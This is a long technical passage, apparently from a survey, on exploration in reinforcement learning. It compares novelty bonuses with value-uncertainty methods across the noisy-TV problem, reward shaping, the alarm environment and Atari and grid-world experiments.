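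Besides requiring more computation, training an ensemble can make its individual members perform worse. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained bootstrapped DQN with ten separate networks on 55 Atari games. In most games, the individual members played worse than a single Double DQN agent trained on the same number of frames. Each member generates only a tenth of the training data and has to learn from the other members' games as well, in which they often choose actions it would not.

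To isolate this cause, they trained two agents on identical batches of data, but one agent played 90% of the episodes that produced the data and the other played only 10%. The second agent did much worse than the first, and the gap was about as large as the gap between a single agent and the members of the ensemble. Since both agents learned from the same data, the second must have done worse because it had produced so little of that data itself.

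A majority vote among the ten members often made up for the loss. In most games where bootstrapped DQN beat Double DQN, the gain came from this vote, which has little to do with exploration. Bootstrapped DQN's Atari scores are therefore weak evidence that it explores better, as results from Chen and colleagues' voting agent had already suggested. Lin and colleagues add that the wider range of data probably helps, but that the harder learning problem can hide the benefit.

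Smaller ensembles and shared layers improved the individual members but also made them more alike, so combining their votes helped less. A larger replay buffer helped on some robot tasks but not consistently on Atari. Training each network to also predict the values learned by all the others worked better, because it improves each network's features without making their policies the same. On Atari, this increased the parameter count by at most 5%. On a simulated humanoid with a small replay buffer, it reduced the members' shortfall from roughly 3,000 points to about 500.

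Methods based on value uncertainty can also require more changes to an existing agent than a novelty bonus does. An RND bonus needs two extra networks and a new term in the reward, so it fits almost any algorithm, including PPO, which learns only from recent data. Bootstrapped DQN needs an algorithm that can learn from other policies' data, separate targets for every head, a record of which head trains on which step, and a rule for choosing a head each episode. DEVOTE adds a second policy, correctors, networks for later uncertainty and a schedule of resets. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also changed SAC itself, for example by removing its second critic and having the remaining one predict a distribution over values.

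## When do novelty bonuses lead an agent astray?

A novelty bonus is easier to add to an existing agent than an estimate of value uncertainty, but it gives the agent a goal besides its task. This does little harm if the bonus fades as the agent learns and if new places tend to be the rewarding ones, but neither condition always holds.

### The noisy-TV problem

Suppose an agent tries to predict its next observation and receives the squared error as a bonus. It finds a device that shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, so the agent receives a bonus of 0.25 at every step, however long it watches. It would receive no bonus in a corridor it has learned to predict, so it stays with the device. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which the agent watches static on a television.

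*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes noise already present in the environment from noise the agent triggers itself, for instance with a remote control. The curiosity module's features can filter out leaves moving in the breeze, but they are less effective at filtering out a screen the agent controls with the remote, because a new picture shows that the agent has just pressed the button.

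The agent can also find noise in Montezuma's Revenge. To stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves, researchers often make the game randomly repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent at the edge of a room then can't predict which room it will see next. Burda and colleagues found that an agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation ended up going back and forth between two rooms. This helps explain why it scored only 400 in the comparison where RND scored 8,152. Agents behaved similarly in Pitfall! and Private Eye.

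RND avoids this problem because its target depends only on the current observation, and both rooms soon become familiar. It is still vulnerable to noise in the observations, such as a television that keeps showing new pictures. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested this in a maze with four rooms, adding a random number between 0 and 11 to every observation in one of them. An agent using PPO and RND spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent that learned to reach a given goal without a novelty bonus. Its success rate fell by about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent. The harm was modest, perhaps because a single random number becomes familiar far more easily than a stream of random images.

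### Paying only for what the agent can learn

One remedy goes back to Schmidhuber's curiosity, which rewards improvement in the agent's predictions instead of their errors. Hou and colleagues' version, Learning Progress Monitoring, gives the bonus

expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

If training reduces the error for a door from 0.40 to 0.10, the bonus is ln(0.40/0.10), or about 1.4. For the random device, the error is 0.25 both before and after training, so the bonus is zero. Because any single error may be unusually large or small, a second network learns to predict the previous model's error. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained and is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing. The theorem doesn't cap the bonus, so a larger bonus doesn't necessarily mean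 more information.

Another approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) trains a network to predict both the next observation and how much it will vary. For the random device, the squared error and the predicted variance are both 0.25, so the bonus is zero. In a grid world where one action filled about half of the observation with random numbers, this agent explored almost as well as without the noise, while an agent with a plain prediction-error bonus visited far fewer states. However, the network has to learn the variance first, and until it does, the agent still gets a bonus for noise. In a test with images of digits, Hou and colleagues found that this took about 400 training steps, compared with 150 for learning progress.

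Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, use an ensemble of models that all predict the result of an action. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

b(s, a) = (1/K) Σ ‖fₖ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where f̄ is the average of the K predictions. Pathak and colleagues used five models with different starting weights and resampled data. If the agent has watched the random device n times, each model predicts roughly the share of ones in its own sample. These shares vary between models with a variance of about 0.25/n, so the bonus falls to 0.0025 after a hundred observations, even though each model's squared error stays near 0.25. In a 3D maze, this agent performed about as well as one with a prediction-error bonus, and better once the maze contained a television that the agent could control.

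Another advantage of this bonus is that the agent can calculate it before acting. This let Pathak and colleagues train a robot arm by gradient descent directly on the bonus. The arm touched objects it had not seen in training in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an arm trained on a curiosity bonus by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Hou and colleagues compared several of these bonuses in a version of Mountain Car with an extra control. Switching it on froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. They measured how much of the space of positions and speeds each agent visited, averaged over five runs:

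| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error with inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Inverse-model features lost the most, as expected when the agent controls the noise. Learning progress and the ensemble differed under noise by less than the variation between runs, and the ensemble explored more when there was no noise. So making a bonus resistant to noise can somewhat reduce exploration in an environment without noise.

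Ensembles also need more memory and computation. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares an ensemble with 26.5 million parameters to a single prediction model with 2.65 million. The members can also agree too soon, as value networks do when trained only on zeros. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026), Furutanpey and Dustdar planned to use disagreement within an ensemble that predicts returns to measure what their agent had yet to learn. The variance between the ensemble's heads was only about 10⁻⁷, so they used a visit count instead. They also subtract a penalty for randomness, which gives the agent a reason to leave a television once there is nothing more to learn from it.

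### Which bonuses fade

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that a bonus based on information gain converges to zero as the agent learns how its environment works. The action values then converge to those of the original task, so the bonus doesn't distort the agent's choices forever. The proof assumes that the agent's prior doesn't rule out the true environment and that Gaussian noise is added to the result of each action. A bonus based on prediction error has no such guarantee, because noise can keep the error high indefinitely.

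To calculate the actual information gain, the agent has to update its posterior after every step, which takes a lot of computation for a large network, and it learns the bonus only after it has acted. The expected information gain, Lindley's measure, avoids both problems. If two models both give the device a 50% chance of showing a 1, the expected gain is zero, as it is for a coin known to be fair. If one model predicts 90% and the other 10%, their average is still 50%, which has one bit of uncertainty, but each model alone has only 0.47 bits, so the agent expects to gain the difference of 0.53 bits. Caron and colleagues show that for an ensemble, the expected information gain equals a measure of how much the members' predicted distributions disagree.

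How fast the bonus fades depends on how hard the environment is to learn. For one class of Bayesian models, the rate after n samples is

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where d is the number of inputs and α measures how smooth the environment's response is. With d = 2 and α = 2, this is n^(−1/3), so reducing the bonus to a tenth takes a thousand times as much data. With 20 inputs and the same smoothness, it takes a trillion times as much. The rate applies to data collected at random, and an agent that chooses its own data can sometimes do better. Count bonuses fade too, at their usual rate of 1/√n, but only for states that the agent can recognise as the same.

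### New but irrelevant

A bonus that responds only to what the agent can learn may still lead the agent to learn the wrong things. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a linear bandit, where an action with features x earns xᵀθ on average and the agent must learn the weights θ. A density bonus rewards actions whose features differ from those already tried, while value uncertainty measures how wrong the agent's estimate of xᵀθ could be.

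Suppose there are two features, and the agent has tried the action (1, 0) 99 times, with an average reward of −1. With a prior variance and a noise variance of 1, the standard deviation of the first weight is now 0.1 and that of the second is still 1. The agent could next try the following actions:

| Action | Distance from what the agent has tried | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.0 | about −3 ± 0.3 |
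| (0, 0) | 1.0 | exactly 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.4 | 0 ± 1 |

A density bonus that grows with distance is largest for (3, 0), which is almost certainly the worst of the three. It also gives a bonus for (0, 0), whose reward is zero whatever the weights are. Only (0, 1) could turn out better than an action the agent already understands. Better image features or more accurate counts wouldn't help, because the density is already correct but doesn't measure whether an action could turn out better.

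Video games may make this problem look smaller than it is. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as their only reward, and in most of the games the agents' scores still rose. In Breakout, for example, destroying a brick earns points and also makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated, which attracts a curious agent. They suggest that game designers are good at arranging new experiences to lead players through the task. But in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than one that acted at random.

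### The weight of the bonus

A novelty bonus competes with the extrinsic reward, so its size matters even when it fades as intended. Suppose an agent knows a path that pays 1 per episode and no longer gives any bonus. It can instead take a detour through 100 states, which gives no extrinsic reward but pays a bonus of 0.05/√n in each state, where n is the number of visits including the current one. Without discounting, the detour pays

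100 × 0.05/√n = 5/√n

The detour's novelty bonus is 5 on the first trip, 2.5 on the fourth and 1 on the 25th. The agent therefore prefers the detour for the first 24 trips and gives up a reward of 1 on each.

The number of wasted trips grows with the square of the weight. If the bonus is 0.5/√n, the detour stays attractive for 2,500 episodes. With a thousand such detours and the original weight, the agent spends about 25,000 episodes on them before it settles on the known path. If the world is unbounded and always contains another new detour, the next one always yields 5, and the agent may never return to the known path, even though the bonus for each state fades as it should.

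A smaller bonus weight reduces this waste but also makes the agent less willing to give up reward to explore. Burda and colleagues' RND agent had both problems. Once it had collected all the rewards it knew how to get reliably in Montezuma's Revenge, it kept interacting with dangerous objects by jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations keep earning the agent a bonus because they are hard to get into and so stay rare in its experience.

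The same agent failed to save keys for the last two doors because the bonus was too small. The designer could increase the bonus's weight until saving keys was worthwhile, but this would also make the skull more attractive. The agent needed a larger bonus for one particular kind of new situation, which depended on what the keys would be useful for later.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

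The detour shows that an intrinsic reward can change which policy is optimal, at least while the bonus lasts. Reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide an agent, has the same problem, and in 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues found a form that avoids it. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the condition. The designer assigns each state a number φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives the extra reward

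F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

when it moves from s to s′. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γᴺφ(s_N) − φ(s₀)

because all the potentials in between cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, every route from the same starting state earns the same total, so the extra reward can't make a worse policy optimal. For example, moving from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 1 earns 1 without discounting, and moving back costs 1. A direct bonus of 1 for reaching the second state would instead pay again on every round trip.

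Most novelty bonuses don't have this form, and they change as the agent learns. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) developed a way to convert them to it in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the conversion in effect gives the agent its bonuses as usual, then subtracts their total at the last step of the episode. The first trip along the detour then gains 5 in bonuses and loses 5 at the end, so the known path is better from the start. The bonuses can still speed up learning, probably because the subtraction takes a while to affect the estimates for earlier steps. In small grid worlds, the conversion kept agents from settling on a worse policy. The guarantee requires episodes that end and bonuses that don't depend on later actions, although *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in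 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a newer method that replaces the second requirement with a correction computed during training.

Lidayan and colleagues object that bonuses meant to reward information shouldn't be cancelled when an episode ends, because what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next. They let the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced in training, and require that it never falls and has an upper limit. In an environment with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, the potential could be the number of different levers tried so far. It rises with each new lever but can't exceed 100. Eventually it hardly rises at all, and from then on the bonus can give a worse policy only a negligible advantage. Their agent tried more levers than an agent that relied on epsilon-greedy exploration, and it still settled on the right lever. An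 agent with a bonus for varying its actions never settled, because switching between levers kept earning the bonus.

Whether a potential-based bonus speeds up learning depends on the choice of potential. In Mountain Car, the car has to build up speed by first driving up the opposite slope. When Lidayan and colleagues rewarded the agent for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus, because reaching the goal ended the episode. When they used the current distance as a potential, the bonus no longer changed the best policy, but the agent learned no faster than without it, possibly because it lost the bonus whenever the car rolled back. Using the greatest distance reached so far in training as the potential solved both problems.

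This method alone would not solve the agent's problem in the unbounded world. The number of different states the agent can visit there has no upper limit, so the guarantee doesn't apply unless the designer caps the potential.

### The alarm environment

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) considers an agent that maximises its intrinsic reward exactly and has no extrinsic reward, so imperfect learning and badly chosen weights cannot explain any failures.

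Their example is a machine whose alarm will either ring once, after a delay the agent doesn't know, or never ring. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and its display then stays off. In play mode, the display stays on and responds to the agent's buttons with digits and random colours, but the machine doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. It also knows from the start exactly how the display behaves, so it can learn nothing from watching the display.

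Inspection is therefore more informative than playing. An agent that has inspected the machine could generate a realistic record of the display by flipping coins and following the known rule, but an agent that has played can't reproduce the answer about the alarm, because an alarm that has been silent for any finite period might ring later or never ring. Viteri and colleagues generalize this comparison by saying that one policy explores at least as well as another if its records can be turned into the records the other would have produced, to any desired accuracy and in every possible world.

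Three common kinds of intrinsic reward fail this test:

- **Visit counts.** The machine can show four different observations, and the agent earns 1/√n for the nth occurrence of each. After inspection, nearly every observation is a zero, and over 10,000 steps the bonuses add up to about 200. An agent that plays and always presses the button for the higher digit sees three kinds of observation regularly and earns about 337. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest total skips inspection if the agent counts its bonuses over 64 steps or more.
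- **Prediction error.** If the agent earns a bonus for how surprising an observation is, the first observation is worth two bits on average in either mode. After that, the random colour is worth one more bit each time the display changes, while a blank display is worth nothing. The agent therefore plays, whatever its discount.
- **Empowerment.** This reward measures how much influence the agent's actions have on what it will observe. The buttons control the digit only while the display is on, so the agent keeps it on.

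The standard is strict because it requires accuracy in every possible world. Under Viteri and colleagues' prior, there is a 50% chance that the alarm never rings, and each further delay is half as likely as the one before. After ten silent opportunities, an agent in play mode would put the chance of a later alarm at about 1 in 1,000, so by its own beliefs it has lost very little by not inspecting. Still, the example shows that these rewards can lead an agent to choose endless variety over an answer that is available at once, even when it knows it can learn nothing from the variety.

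An agent that maximises discounted information gain inspects, because it then gets one bit of information about the alarm immediately rather than later. This advantage disappears if the agent sums its rewards over an infinite future without discounting, since inspecting at the start and listening forever both yield two bits in total on average.

How an agent measures a change in its beliefs also matters. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, the agent can learn either four unknown bits at once or only three of them, one after another. Information gain correctly ranks the four bits higher. But suppose the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds. Learning all four bits at once then earns 1.875, while learning three bits separately earns 1 for each, or 3 in total, so the agent chooses the three bits even though it learns less.

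### When intrinsic rewards succeed

Viteri and colleagues prove that if one policy explores strictly better than another by their test, total information gain without discounting always gives it a higher score. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and that the agent's prior gives every world a positive probability. The same result holds for the Brier reward, which adds up the squared changes in the probabilities. The theorem does not apply to the alarm, which has infinitely many possible delays. Even in a finite world, the agent may have to choose between two pieces of information if looking at one destroys the other, and no reward can remove that conflict.

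These conditions hold in the room with a hundred doors, where an agent that uses posterior sampling never reads the sign. Reading the sign gives log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information, while opening one door gives 0.08 bits on average. An agent rewarded for information gain therefore reads the sign first and learns where the prize is.

But the theorem is about how much an agent learns, regardless of whether that information is useful. If the room also contains a telephone directory, a single page may hold thousands of bits that the agent doesn't know. With discounting, the same agent would read the directory first, although nothing in it could help find the prize. Information gain is a good guide to reward only if most of what the agent can learn is relevant to the task, or if the designer restricts the bonus to relevant facts.

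## Do experiments bear out the rule about dense and sparse rewards?

We can't tell from the scores quoted so far whether agents need novelty bonuses when rewards are sparse, because the agents also differed in their learning algorithms and in how long they trained. A fair test would give every method the same learning algorithm, the same amount of training and equal effort in tuning. It would also test methods from both families on dense and sparse rewards, since the rule covers both. Most comparisons fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

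### The same agent with different bonuses

In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested four novelty bonuses by adding each in turn to Rainbow. Rainbow is a descendant of DQN that learns a distribution over returns, updates its values over several steps at once and replays experiences more often if it predicted them badly. The bonuses were RND, the curiosity module and two versions of pseudo-counts, one with the original fast-learning density model and one with PixelCNN. For comparison, they ran Rainbow with epsilon-greedy exploration and with NoisyNet. Every agent trained for 200 million frames, with five runs per game, and the games used "sticky actions", which repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. As is customary, they tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge.

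In that game, RND and both kinds of pseudo-counts averaged about 5,000 points, far more than epsilon-greedy, while the curiosity module gained little. RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts, so its higher published scores are probably due in large part to the learning algorithm and the longer training.

Bellemare and colleagues had classed six other games as hard to explore with sparse rewards. The average scores after 50 million frames, a quarter of the way through training, show how little the result carried over to them:

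| Game | Epsilon-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts (original model) | Curiosity module | NoisyNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 | 2,493 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 | 12,156 | 96 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 | 1,443 | 1,220 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 951 | 904 |
| Solaris | 2,273 | 2,347 | 1,921 | 2,076 | 2,064 |
| Freeway | 33.4 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.4 | 33.7 |
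| Pitfall! | −4.0 | −3.6 | −13.9 | −13.1 | −4.5 |

The curiosity module's score in Private Eye is the one large gain outside Montezuma's Revenge. Over the full 200 million frames, Ali Taïga and colleagues saw no real difference between the bonuses and epsilon-greedy on these six games, except in Gravitar, where epsilon-greedy was clearly better. The games were considered hard because DQN with epsilon-greedy did badly at them, but a stronger learner no longer does badly at several of them. Two of the games don't help compare the methods, since all the methods fail at Pitfall! and do well at Freeway. So fewer of the sparse Atari games are real tests of the rule than it seems.

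Pseudo-counts with the original model often lowered scores on easy games. In Robotank they scored 4.6 after 50 million frames, compared with 62 for epsilon-greedy, although in Seaquest they almost quadrupled the score. RND and the curiosity module matched epsilon-greedy on a standard set of five mostly easy games but never beat it. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered about as many others, and the gains weren't concentrated in hard-to-explore games. Methods that did well in Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse on the suite as a whole.

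NoisyNet was the only method to improve on epsilon-greedy across the suite. Its noise doesn't reliably track what the agent has yet to learn, so this result doesn't count in favor of value uncertainty. The study included no ensemble or other proper estimate of value uncertainty, so it tests only the part of the rule about novelty.

Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge favours large bonuses, which could hurt scores in easy games. To test this, Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and the original pseudo-counts on five other games, including Pong and Breakout. The best weight for RND did not change, and the best weight for pseudo-counts fell to a fifth of its earlier value. Scores rose in the games used for tuning but not in the other easy games, and both bonuses still helped in Montezuma's Revenge.

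More training didn't make the bonuses much more effective either. With 1 billion frames, scores kept rising in the easy games, but in the sparse-reward games most agents levelled off or got worse. Only RND in Montezuma's Revenge kept improving. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that the bonus may fade while the agent is stuck, so the agent almost stops exploring. But they had chosen the settings for 200 million frames, so longer runs might do better with settings chosen for that length.

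The results of Ali Taïga and colleagues are strong evidence that novelty bonuses don't solve sparse rewards in general, but weaker evidence that they are useless there. Rainbow's replay may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus, because once the agent has found a rare reward, it can train on that step many times without returning to it. Their experiments also left out the improvements that earlier researchers had combined with their bonuses. This isolates the effect of the bonus, as a fair test should, but it understates how well a bonus can perform if it needs a second value function or a different kind of return.

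### One difficulty at a time

An Atari game mixes several difficulties. Two studies from the University of Alberta separate them with small environments that each pose a single problem. Yasui's *An Empirical Study of Exploration Strategies for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared twelve exploration methods in six such environments. Nearly all the methods used the same Q-learning agent, whose values were weighted sums of fixed features. After training, Yasui switched exploration off and measured how much reward the learned policy collected in 100,000 steps, with 72 runs per method.

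Four of the environments matter most for the rule:

- **Sparse reward.** In a version of Mountain Car, the agent gets a reward only at the goal.
- **Misleading reward.** A corridor gives small rewards at its left end that shrink towards the right, and a large reward waits at the right end.
- **High-variance reward.** A short corridor has a small steady reward on the left and a highly variable one with a larger average on the right.
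- **A long approach.** A skier can go downhill at once for a small reward, or first walk a long way for a larger one.

In the sparse task, agents with count bonuses or RND reached the goal about as often as an agent that acted at random. Starting with high value estimates worked well, and so did L-UCLS, a method that learns how far off its value estimates might be and adds a matching margin when it chooses actions. These results are the reverse of what the rule predicts. But epsilon-greedy also solved the task, so random actions must reach the goal fairly often, and the reward isn't sparse in the strict sense. The experiment therefore shows that a reward bonus can hinder learning, but not what an agent needs when random behaviour finds nothing.

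The skier is a better test of that, because random actions rarely produce the long walk. L-UCLS with a value bonus and high starting values consistently found the better route. Agents with reward bonuses found it in some runs and took the small reward in others, and epsilon-greedy always went straight downhill. In the corridor with misleading rewards, reward bonuses usually led the agent to the large reward, while epsilon-greedy and NoisyNet stayed with the small ones. So directed exploration mattered in the corridor even though rewards were frequent.

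The variable-reward problem was the hardest, although the agent could reach either reward in about ten steps. No method found the better policy consistently. L-UCLS, the only method that did well on all the other problems, was one of only four agents whose median run beat random behaviour on this one. According to the rule, value uncertainty should have handled this case easily.

Yasui concludes that inflating the values works better than adding to the rewards because the agent receives a reward bonus only after it has explored, the same reason Wahab and colleagues later gave. A method that combined high starting values with a reward bonus mostly behaved like the other reward bonuses, which suggests that the bonus distracts the agent from untried actions. How the bonus was applied made more difference than what it measured. This matters for the rule because novelty usually enters through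 the reward and value uncertainty through the choice of action, so a comparison of the two families can easily confuse the effect of what a bonus measures with the effect of how it is applied.

The advantage disappeared when the methods used neural networks. *An Empirical Study of Model-Free Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2021) tested agents on recalibrated versions of the same environments, with 30 runs of 500,000 steps, and measured the reward collected in the last tenth of training. No method did well in every environment, and none averaged 75% of the best possible reward. Bootstrapped values with random prior functions came last, behind even a purely greedy agent. High starting values faded too soon, as Rashid and colleagues had warned they would in neural networks. A count bonus improved on the greedy agent in every environment, but mostly by very little. In the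 sparse task, only epsilon-greedy and NoisyNet did reasonably well.

With fixed features instead of a neural network, almost all the same methods improved greatly, and L-UCLS again did well in nearly every environment. Zhao did not test a neural version of L-UCLS, so the study doesn't show whether a deep value bonus would also have outperformed the others.

Zhao also found that the bootstrapped agent failed partly because it followed one randomly chosen value function until the episode ended, and these episodes had no time limit. If the chosen function kept the agent going back and forth in one spot, it stayed there for the rest of training. Choosing a new function at every step helped a lot in three environments, including the sparse one, but hurt in the corridor with variable rewards. In the deep sea, where every episode ends after N moves, switching at every step makes exploration hopeless.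 An agent's ranking can therefore depend on whether a task has a time limit, which is separate from how dense its rewards are.

Newer deep methods have done better against RND, including the value bonus from Wahab and colleagues in small environments and DEVOTE on two tasks with frequent but misleading rewards.

### Frequent rewards that don't help

If reward density decides whether a novelty bonus is useful, then adding frequent rewards to a sparse task should make the bonus unnecessary. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested this by changing only the rewards. They trained agents using PPO with either no bonus or one of two episodic bonuses, E3B and NovelD. The agents used six network architectures, five of which had a memory, and each combination was run ten times.

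In the main task, an invisible path leads across a grid to a goal. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent can learn it by trial and error if it remembers its mistakes. Reaching the goal earns 1. Three variants add something to this:

- a reward of 0.1 for getting further along the path
- a tiny reward for re-entering tiles that the agent already knows, paid about as often as the reward for progress
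- a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path

The tiny reward can't change the best policy. Even if the agent collected it forever, the discounted total would be about 0.16, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. For RetNet, one of the architectures with the best memory, the success rates were:

| Rewards | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| Goal and progress along the path | 75% | 61% | 78% |
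| Goal and known tiles | 7% | 55% | 53% |
| Goal and penalty for leaving the path | 0% | 55% | 57% |

Rewards for progress removed the need for a bonus, and E3B then hurt performance. Rewards for known tiles were just as frequent, but they made the agent without a bonus perform worse, and both bonuses helped as much as when only reaching the goal was rewarded. So the benefit of a bonus depended on whether the frequent rewards taught the agent something it needed for the task, not on density alone.

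The penalty had the most drastic effect. An agent that follows the path perfectly never incurs it, but without a bonus, every architecture ended up with a success rate of zero. The agents learned to move around on tiles they had already found to be safe until time ran out. Adding either bonus solved the problem. E3B's bonus per step was 2.6 times the size of the penalty and NovelD's was only 0.3 times, so a bonus can work even when it is smaller than the penalty.

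A bonus also helps only if the agent can use what it finds. With rewards only at the goal, E3B raised the success rate of an agent with a GRU, a common but weaker kind of memory, from 14% to just 18%. For an agent without memory, the rate fell from 6% to zero. In a second task, the agent had to look at an object near the start and turn the right way at a distant junction. Three architectures did no better than chance without a bonus and reached more than 90% with E3B. In a third task, the agent saw ten symbols and had to repeat them backwards. Bonuses made hardly any difference, whether the agent was rewarded for each symbol or only at the end, because it had nothing to search for. The same bonus had different effects in the three tasks, even though the basic version of each rewards only final success.

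Malegaonkar and colleagues explain the differences with reward machines, small automata that reproduce the rewards of a task. For the invisible path, a reward machine needs only one state, because it can give a reward of 1 at the goal without storing the path. The rewards therefore don't directly train the agent to remember the path, although it needs that memory to succeed. For the ten symbols, any reward machine has to store the whole sequence. They prove that if every possible reward machine for a task contains all the memory the task requires, and looking ahead can't improve on the action with the best immediate reward, then taking that action is optimal, so there is nothing for a bonus to correct. But the analysis is only practical for small tasks, and it doesn't fully account for the difference between the first two tasks.

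Dann and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for epsilon-greedy exploration, which can fail when frequent rewards lie in the wrong corner of a grid. The new experiments show that a novelty bonus can correct this kind of failure. Their main limitation is that they include no agent that tracks value uncertainty. Such an agent might also have left the safe tiles, or it might have estimated the penalty accurately and stayed.

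### Letting the agent decide

If a designer can't tell from the rewards which kind of exploration a task needs, the agent can try several and keep the one that brings the most reward. Never Give Up trains a family of policies with different weights on the novelty bonus. *Agent57* (2020) builds on it by adding a controller that picks one policy at the start of each episode. The controller is a bandit algorithm with one arm per policy, and its reward is the episode's extrinsic return, which excludes the bonus. The policies change as they learn, so an ordinary bandit algorithm would rely too much on old results. Agent57 therefore uses one designed for rewards that change over time.

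In Pong, policies that seek novelty lose points, so the controller soon has reason to pick them less often. In Montezuma's Revenge, every policy scores zero at first, so the controller has no basis for preferring one and keeps trying them all until one finds a reward. The controller explores according to its uncertainty about extrinsic return, while the policies it chooses from explore by novelty. With this arrangement, Agent57 became the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of the standard Atari set.

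Its successor MEME, from *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), uses 16 policies and a single central bandit controller. Each policy pairs a weight on the bonus with a discount factor, and the policy that ignores novelty has the highest discount factor. The controller's settings apparently mattered little. Neither agent tests the rule cleanly, because both combine the controller with many other improvements. But they make the rule less important in practice, because nobody has to classify a game's rewards as dense or sparse beforehand.

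*VDSC* (Captari, Sasso and Sabatelli, 2024) uses both kinds of signal to decide when to explore. The agent is Rainbow, and its exploratory actions are random. One signal compares the value the agent predicted five steps ago with the reward it has collected since plus the value it predicts now. If it predicted 10, has collected 3 and now expects another 4, the discrepancy without discounting is 3. The other signal is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has seen screens with the same compressed code. The agent turns each signal into a probability of exploring, scaled so that it explores in about 1% of steps overall, and averages the two. Neither signal is added to the reward, so they can't distort the task.

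The main comparison used four games, with three runs each and 100 million frames. Combining the value and novelty signals scored highest in Frostbite and Gravitar, ahead of epsilon-greedy, NoisyNet and each signal alone. Bellemare and colleagues had classed both games as hard to explore, but Frostbite has dense rewards and Gravitar sparse ones, so adding novelty to a value signal helped in one game of each kind. The evidence is thin, though. Captari and colleagues did not include RND or an ensemble in the comparison, and the value discrepancy also rises when rewards are merely random. Single random actions are not deep exploration either.

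### Montezuma's Revenge as a test

The highest scores on the hardest Atari games now come from using novelty to steer a search, as in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026), rather than from training agents to maximise a novelty bonus. The program runs many copies of the game in parallel, repeating a random action in each for a short stretch. When a copy loses a life, the program resets it to the state of the surviving copy with the highest score, or, if several are tied, the one among them with the largest RND error. PPO then learns to play from the best recorded runs, starting near the end of each and working backwards.

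| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| BYOL-Hindsight, a recent prediction-error bonus | about 14,500 | about 16,200 | about 2,300 |
| Go-Explore, an earlier search method | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

These figures are for agents without game-specific knowledge. With such knowledge, Go-Explore had scored about 400,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge by 2019, the figure that Ali Taïga and colleagues cite.

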